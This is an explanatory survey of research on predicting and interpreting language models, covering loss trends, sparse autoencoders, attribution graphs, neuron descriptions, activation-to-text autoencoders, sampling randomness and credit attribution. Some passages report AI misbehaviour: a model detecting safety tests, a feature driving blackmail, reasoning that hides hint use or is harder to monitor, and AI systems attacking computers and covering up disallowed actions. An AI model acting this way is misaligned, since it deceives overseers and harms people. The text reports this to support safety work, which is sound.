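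Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does the sum. It represents numbers as angles, and it scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b by adding up several terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right)$$

with a different whole number k in each. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every term equals 1. A wrong answer can come close to 1 in some of the terms but not in all of them, so the right answer gets the highest total.

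The researchers could then measure how much of this mechanism was present at each point in training. It grew steadily while the network's scores on new sums were still poor. The scores jumped late in training, as the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering.

A gauge like this for the abilities of large models would be very useful to developers. But Nanda and colleagues could build theirs only because they already understood the finished mechanism, in a tiny network doing a task with a known mathematical structure. Their network trained repeatedly on a few thousand sums, whereas a large language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times. Grokking shows that a sudden jump can have a gradual cause, but it doesn't show that most jumps in large models do.

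### The break in the loss trend

Average loss seemed to be the predictable part of progress in language models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that most techniques developers use are ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which he calls a "much simpler and less interpretable process". He proposes tracking pretraining by its log-perplexity, another name for the loss.

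In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, analysed the results of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means the correct token typically became about 2 per cent more probable each year in the first period and 17 per cent in the second.

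A break in this trend doesn't necessarily mean that a scaling law has failed, because scaling laws relate loss to model size and data, not to dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation in place of dates. If OpenAI suddenly used much more computation in 2026, the new models might fit an old scaling law. If computation grew by the same multiple every year, the loss should have fallen more and more slowly, and better data or methods would have to explain the acceleration.

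gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous member of the LessWrong forum, offers an ordinary explanation. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research to its models at once. This fits the observation by Mowshowitz that GPT-5.2 had hardly better pretraining than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. gw does not claim to be certain, but considers this the explanation that others have to beat.

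Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. The chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's software cuts text into tokens. A model with a loss of 0.5 per token on a 100-token text has a total loss of 50. If new software cuts the same text into 80 tokens and the total stays at 50, the loss per token rises to 0.625, although the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI made this change with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. But it could have hidden some earlier progress and made the contrast between the two periods look too large.

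Broader measures of ability may not have departed from their trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, describes a METR research note on why two indexes of models' capabilities showed no acceleration to match the loss. The note's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Using them better can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. The article also gives a range of four to ten for the acceleration in OpenAI's loss, depending on how METR fits the trend, and reports a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic.

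Loss and ability can diverge widely. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so one such token in the test text would make its loss infinite.

### Data, size or method

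Two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and so can't be traced to a larger network or better pretraining text. Pretraining still mattered, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model can already produce.

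In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much recent progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Roughly half of the improvement therefore came without a lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

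Researchers can also separate the sources of the gains within pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose several years between 2019 and 2025 and, for each one, collected a public training corpus and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models with different combinations of corpus and recipe. Better data cut the computation needed to reach the same test performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

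This is a more direct test than comparing finished products, because the researchers could change the data and the training method separately. But their largest models used about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed, and the tests were fairly easy. The two factors also describe average performance on ten benchmarks, so they don't show whether the data or the method produced a particular skill.

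Outsiders have more trouble separating the causes in commercial models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models reason in text before answering, and spending more computation on each answer. These changes came within the same few months. One clue is that progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions.

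To separate the effects of size, data and method, a developer would have to train models with every combination of the old and new versions of each. That makes eight combinations, or 40 training runs with five random seeds for each. If each run took two months, as training Mistral Large 4 did, doing them one after another would take more than six years. The results might still not identify a single cause. If an ability appeared only when the larger network was trained on the newer data, it would depend on size and data jointly, as with two documents whose effects multiply.

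## Explaining behaviour from a model's internal computations

Researchers who can't afford to retrain a large model can still study its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues used this approach to explain in detail how a tiny network does addition. But in a language model with billions of weights, researchers first have to decide which internal numbers, or combinations of them, to try to explain.

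### Why one neuron can have several jobs

The obvious unit to examine is the neuron, which combines its inputs into a single number. A network would be easy to interpret if each neuron responded to only one thing, such as Paris or dates, but many respond to more than one. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

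Researchers usually explain this by superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three features: cats, cars and dates. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{cats} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{cars} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{dates} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

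To measure a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's output by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results.

| Features present | Neuron outputs | Reading for cats | Reading for cars | Reading for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cats and cars | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference, since the text contains no cars or dates. They do no harm if the network sets negative readings to zero, as many networks do. But when cats and cars appear together, each registers at only half its strength, and when all three features appear, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the others, two or more will appear together in only about 3 texts in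 10,000.

Neither neuron in this example has a single meaning, although each of the three directions stands for one thing. The first neuron's activation rises for cats and falls for both cars and dates. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in this example, so the layer can hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference between any two.

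### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this overlap. It takes in the activations from one layer of the language model, *y*, turns them into a much longer list of numbers, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

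ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the few largest of the rest. Training adjusts the tables W and the constants b to minimise the squared difference between *y* and its copy *ŷ*. Because nearly all of *f* is zero, the autoencoder can only represent each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, which are the features.

This objective doesn't refer to meaning, so the features it produces have no labels. Researchers, or more often a language model, read the texts on which a feature is most active, look at which tokens the feature makes more likely, and propose a label. OpenAI named the "toxic persona" feature it found in GPT-4o in roughly this way.

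Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, used autoencoders to find out what the experts in a mixture-of-experts model do. They studied three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba whose router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. Since a layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, the activation of feature *i* divides exactly among them:

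$$f_i = \sum_{j} g_j \,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

Here *u*ⱼ is the output of expert *j*, *g*ⱼ is the router's weight for that expert, and *w*ᵢ is the row of the encoder that detects the feature. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions on average, while the expert with the largest router weight received only 23 per cent of the weight. In all three layers, at least 85 per cent of features depended mainly on one or two experts.

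Zhuo and colleagues labelled the features that each expert dominated. One expert dealt largely with Java and Android, another with the code for web pages and a third with geography and weather, so the experts had specialised during training. Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise, perhaps because they only counted how often the router chose each expert on texts with broad labels such as "code".

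The autoencoder's copy is never perfect. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with a copy from one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The figures that researchers normally report can make this damage hard to see, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to a much larger cut in training computation than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert loss into computation accurately. Newer autoencoders may also be better. But even a small error could matter if it removed the part of the activations behind the behaviour under investigation.

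### From features to a chain of steps

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from the prompt to the answer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the steps are hard to trace with autoencoder features because each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, and each neuron responds non-linearly to its inputs. Their solution was the transcoder, which uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's neurons.

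In two papers from March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features affected which others as the model processed one prompt. To make one, the researchers ran the prompt, recorded the active features, and held fixed the model's choices about which earlier tokens to draw information from. The effect of one feature on a later one is then its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a feature has an activation of 5, for example, 2.5 might come from one earlier feature, 1.5 from another, and 1 from an "error node", which stands for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The researchers then removed weak connections, grouped similar features, and tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

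In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The graph showed that features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second, and that they affected the words leading up to the rhyme. This suggests that Claude had a rhyme in mind before writing the line, rather than looking for one only at the end. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

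The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations were partial. The error nodes have no interpretation, and because the graphs treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, they can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. In a test on a small 18-layer model, a network with transcoders in place of the neurons predicted the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers also needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

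A feature's label can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that were both active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Both were most active on texts about green and made words for green more likely. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second feature turned out to be about the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

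To see how common the problem is, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, with only one in each group affecting the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, Opus scored 0.46 when it saw the texts that activated each feature most, and 0.36 when it also saw which tokens and later features each one promoted. In a related experiment on blackmail, several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone when strengthened, so an investigator who relied on labels alone could easily have blamed the wrong feature.

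### Whether neurons were readable all along

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up too soon on interpreting neurons. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the standard evidence for superposition was misread. Much of that evidence came from an older image model with almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data.

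In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. After switching a neuron off, the researchers replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.

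The disagreement is partly about what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. Networks may therefore use superposition less often than researchers had assumed.

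A large model can use too many neurons on a single token for anyone to follow, even if every neuron has an accurate label. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. An explanation of one token in the largest model would have to leave out most of those 286,000 neurons or summarise them in groups.

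### Translating activations into sentences

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Such a model, called an activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations, such as whether a hidden instruction is present. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer, for example because they wrote the instruction themselves. However, they have few such cases for the things developers most want to find out, such as whether a model has an undisclosed plan.

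Natural language autoencoders can be trained without known answers. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* points out, nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

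The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction was no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it was perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions missed 20 to 40 per cent of the variation.

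A description can score well and still contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, it might mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. The false detail can still help the second copy, because it points to roughly the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

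They therefore checked important findings in other ways. They tested the carrot couplet again, this time on Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the end of the first line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

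The method has also helped researchers trace a behaviour to a likely source in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it wrote anything in it. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but still paired with responses in the original language. Training on such pairs would plausibly teach a model to guess the user's "real" language. Retraining without the pairs would be a stronger test, but the researchers might not have known to look for them without the descriptions.

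Simpler tools produce single words instead of sentences. One is the Jacobian lens, which estimates the concepts a middle layer represents from how changes to that layer affect later layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026 describes an improved version, and most of the improvement comes from ignoring groups of activations that give poor results.

### What the model says about itself

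Asking a model for its reasons takes much less work than any of these methods, and many models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. But a model's explanation can differ from its computation. Attribution graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts written for people, and learned to do addition separately.

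Other researchers at Anthropic measured the mismatch in 2025. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. The written reasoning mentioned using the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

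These figures come from older models and an unusual situation. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to solve a long problem, and those steps are then more likely to reflect what it is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor chains of thought for signs of an intention to misbehave. They acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and warn that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

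There are signs that written reasoning can explain less of what newer models do, because they need to write less of it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

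### How close this research is to the largest models

The two mixture-of-experts models studied by Zhuo and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues are each about 2 per cent of the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the Claude and GPT models in other studies may be much larger, but their developers have not published their sizes. Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but the measurements in the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues come from a 35-billion-parameter model.

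| Method | Large model studied | What it describes | Measured shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | GPT-4o (size unpublished) | Features active at one layer | In 2024, a loss equivalent to at least 90% of training computation |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | Steps leading to one token | No satisfying insight on about three-quarters of prompts |
| Neuron descriptions | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | When and how strongly a neuron activates | 27% of repairable damage not repaired |
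| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 (size unpublished) | What one activation represents | 20–40% of variance missed |
| Stated reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | The reasons a model gives | 61% of influential hints not mentioned |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The figure for sparse autoencoders is a general estimate for the models of the time, not one specific to GPT-4o.

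### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to show a response by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Researchers have produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For example, sparse autoencoders find features in these networks that look interpretable. In the paper's own example, a simple classifier that used only the activations of an untrained network could judge whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance. The classifier could do this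 because the words of a review affect even random activations, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

The explanations of trained networks may still be right, but researchers need to run the same analysis on a randomised network and show that the trained one gives a clearly better result. By chance alone, a trained network would beat all of 20 randomised versions less than 5 per cent of the time. According to the paper, some of these controls take only a single run of the model, so they are practical for large models too. Experiments that change the output in a predicted way are also harder to dismiss. For example, an edit that changes the rhyme in a couplet couldn't work on a random network, because a random network can't write a couplet.

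Controls of this kind do not help when several explanations fit a trained network equally well. Suppose a model answers "1889" if either of two internal routes is active, and both are active for every question about the Eiffel Tower. Switching off the first route changes nothing, because the second still produces the answer, so a researcher might conclude that the first is irrelevant. A researcher who kept only the first route would conclude that it explains the answer completely. The same problem arises when two web pages in the training data state the same fact. The paper cites exhaustive studies of toy networks in which researchers found many incompatible explanations of one behaviour, even when they accepted only the simplest ones that matched it.

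A researcher who believes that each network carries out a single algorithm can reply that better experiments will reveal it. For example, switching off both routes at once would settle the Eiffel Tower case. The paper accepts that richer experiments help, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations to try. It recommends that researchers report every explanation that still fits the evidence, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of choosing one.

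Simple alternatives sometimes also work better. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers trained directly on activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

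These comparisons are fair if a developer already knows what to detect and has examples of it. Interpretability is more useful when nobody has thought to collect examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data that had produced the misalignment.

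### Complete explanations or useful ones

Many interpretability researchers originally hoped to describe how every component of a network contributes to its behaviour. The best argument for this goal is that a partial explanation can't show that something is absent. If a monitor finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest, or the deception may occur in a part of the model that the monitor doesn't cover. A complete account would rule out the second possibility, and it could also reveal behaviour that no test had triggered. Cammarata's essay shows that some researchers have become more hopeful about full understanding.

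*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned in 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, with regular tests of whether the work is helping. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That model often wrote that a safety test looked like a test, which made its good behaviour hard to trust. Without needing to understand the rest of the network, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal directions associated with treating a prompt as a test and checked whether the model behaved worse.

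On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models do. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and the company needs to explain such incidents soon after they happen. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

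The narrower approach, which captures only part of a model's computation, has so far been better at explaining why a model did a particular thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to find the badly translated training data, whereas the most complete explanations still cover only toy networks. But its success depends partly on luck, because it can find only causes that lie in the part it captures.

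### From an internal part to the documents that formed it

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tried to trace an internal part of a model back to its training data. They used an influence function to estimate how training examples affected that part's performance instead of the model's answer, and computed the gradients and the Hessian over only the part's own weights. They mostly studied induction heads, so they measured how well a head continued patterns from earlier in a text. They used four small Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters and scored all the training text from the period in which the heads form.

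The most influential texts were highly repetitive. They included XML and LaTeX files, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Someone cleaning a training set would probably discard some of this text, but it gives a model many examples of patterns to continue.

Chen and colleagues then retrained the models. When they removed the highest-scoring texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, the heads formed more slowly or less strongly. When they repeated those texts, the heads formed sooner. Removing or repeating random texts made almost no difference. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones rose and fell with the heads. This is further evidence that the heads contribute to that ability, although Chen and colleagues can't exclude a common cause.

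They also had a language model write programs that generate text with the same repetitive patterns. Patterns taken from the smallest model's influential texts raised the head score of the 160-million-parameter model by 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for patterns taken from the larger model's own influential texts. This suggests that developers could sometimes use a small model to find data that will affect a larger one.

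But no particular set of documents was necessary for the heads to form. They continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95 per cent of the training texts during part of the period. Models with and without the influential texts eventually reached similar scores. These texts mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

The method also counts only a text's direct effect on the part's own weights. An induction head relies on information from a head in an earlier layer, so a document that improved the earlier head could matter without receiving a high score. Adding up the effects along the chain would include that document, but would make it hard to tell which head it had influenced. Chen and colleagues inspected the top-ranked texts for two larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain the models because that would have cost too much.

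## Why the exact words cannot be foreseen

Even someone who completely understood a model's training and internal computations could not predict exactly what it would write next, because software draws each token at random from the probabilities the network computes. A reply's language, subject and conclusion are often easy to predict, but its exact wording rarely is.

### From scores to words

At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

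$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The exponential makes every result positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a reply has got as far as "The Eiffel Tower is", and only three tokens could come next.

| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
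|---|---|---|---|
| famous | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| tall | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| beautiful | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "famous", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "tall", and anything higher gives "beautiful". Lowering the temperature makes the leading token more probable. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

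The chosen token becomes part of the text, and the network processes the longer text to score candidates for the next token. After "tall" the reply may give a height, and after "famous" it may give a reason, so one draw can affect everything that follows.

### Why conduct is easier to predict than wording

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it. A token with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise. If a reply of 200 tokens averages one bit per token, its probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If eight billion people had asked the same question every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them had received exactly this reply would be about 2 × 10⁻³³.

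Yet nearly all the likely replies may give 1889 as the year the tower opened. The probability of getting that date is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that contain it, which can be close to 1 even though each individual reply is very unlikely. Rates are also easy to estimate by sampling. If 300 of 1,000 replies contain a joke, the long-run rate is probably between 27 and 33 per cent. OpenAI could use much the same method to track how often its models mentioned goblins, without knowing which reply would mention one next.

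Surveys suggest that models' opinions are fairly stable. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models took the same survey repeatedly. On average, a model changed its answer to a question between two occasions 13 per cent of the time, while two different models disagreed 22 per cent of the time. The rate at which a model changed its answers ranged from 5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that eight of nine models always gave the same answers to value questions when the wording changed, whereas people did so about 85 per cent of the time.

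When a question has many acceptable answers, the content of a model's answer can vary as well as the wording. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) reports that when leading models were asked repeatedly to find the main themes in the same set of customer comments, the themes changed from run to run. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable of the models that gave enough valid answers, with a "theme churn" of 0.616, where 0 would mean that every run found the same themes. Themes that recurred kept their order of importance. A manager who ran the analysis only once could not know which themes would come up again.

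### How alike different models' answers are

Someone who has never used a model can sometimes predict the gist of its reply. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the replies compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. When asked for a motto, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine words, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

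The researchers measured similarity by converting each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers can't say why different models give such similar replies, because companies don't disclose enough about how they train them, but they suggest that the models may have trained on the same data or on one another's output.

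These scores exaggerate how alike the ideas are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that unrelated replies, which score about 0.11, are a poor comparison because any two sensible replies to the same question share a subject and a style. They found that replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

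Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 replies, some of which offered several images. The weaver came fourth, at 13.6 per cent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Many other images, such as a glacier, were rarer. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. When asked for something original, the models gave the most common idea less often, but they did not clearly produce a greater number of ideas. Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reflecting what people write.

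### One token can change the answer

Unpredictable wording matters more if it can change the model's final answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer, then went back to each token and considered the alternatives with a probability of at least 5 per cent. For each alternative, they generated 30 new endings and recorded the final answers. They were looking for forking tokens, where a different choice leads to a very different outcome.

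In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote the name "Mia", after which it almost always answered Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. Some forks were less obvious, such as whether the model opened a bracket at one point in a maths problem. The most likely final answer was $3,528 if it did and $504 if it didn't. Both were wrong, although the correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start.

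A statistical test found at least one sudden shift in the likely outcome in 27 to 43 per cent of answers to maths and general knowledge questions. The figure was 63 per cent for a puzzle about the last letters of names, 7 per cent for short stories and zero for a simple problem about coin flips. The researchers also estimated the model's chance of finishing an answer without drawing a token that would have greatly changed the range of outcomes. The average chance for each of the seven tasks was only 13 to 33 per cent. Small risks can add up over a long text. If each of 200 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a change, the chance of avoiding them all is 13 per cent.

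This result comes from one older model and 30 questions per task, partly because each analysis used about a million tokens. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three similar examples from a small Llama model. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the person whose birthday it was out of the count. When the researchers weakened an internal bias towards common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the sum right.

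Language models can plan some words in advance. Claude, for example, represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with it. But a model can plan one word before its conclusion is settled. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan what they will say, whereas what a language model says may be settled only as it generates the text.

### Credit for a token and credit for a text

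A rule that works for single tokens may fail for a whole text, because each token affects the later ones. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, proved this for counterfactual credit attribution, a standard for models that can consult a set of documents while writing and list the ones they credit. Under this standard, replies that don't credit a document must follow nearly the same probabilities as if the model had never had it. A model that always credits a document automatically meets the standard for that document.

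One counterexample has a single document and two tokens, *a* and *b*. With or without the document, the model starts with *a* 1 per cent of the time and *b* 99 per cent of the time. After *b*, it always writes *a*, and it credits the document if it was given one. After *a*, a model without the document always writes *b*. A model with the document writes *a* and gives credit half the time, and writes *b* without credit the other half.

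| Text | Probability with the document | Credit given | Probability without the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.5% | Yes | 0% |
| *ab* | 0.5% | No | 1% |
| *ba* | 99% | Yes | 99% |

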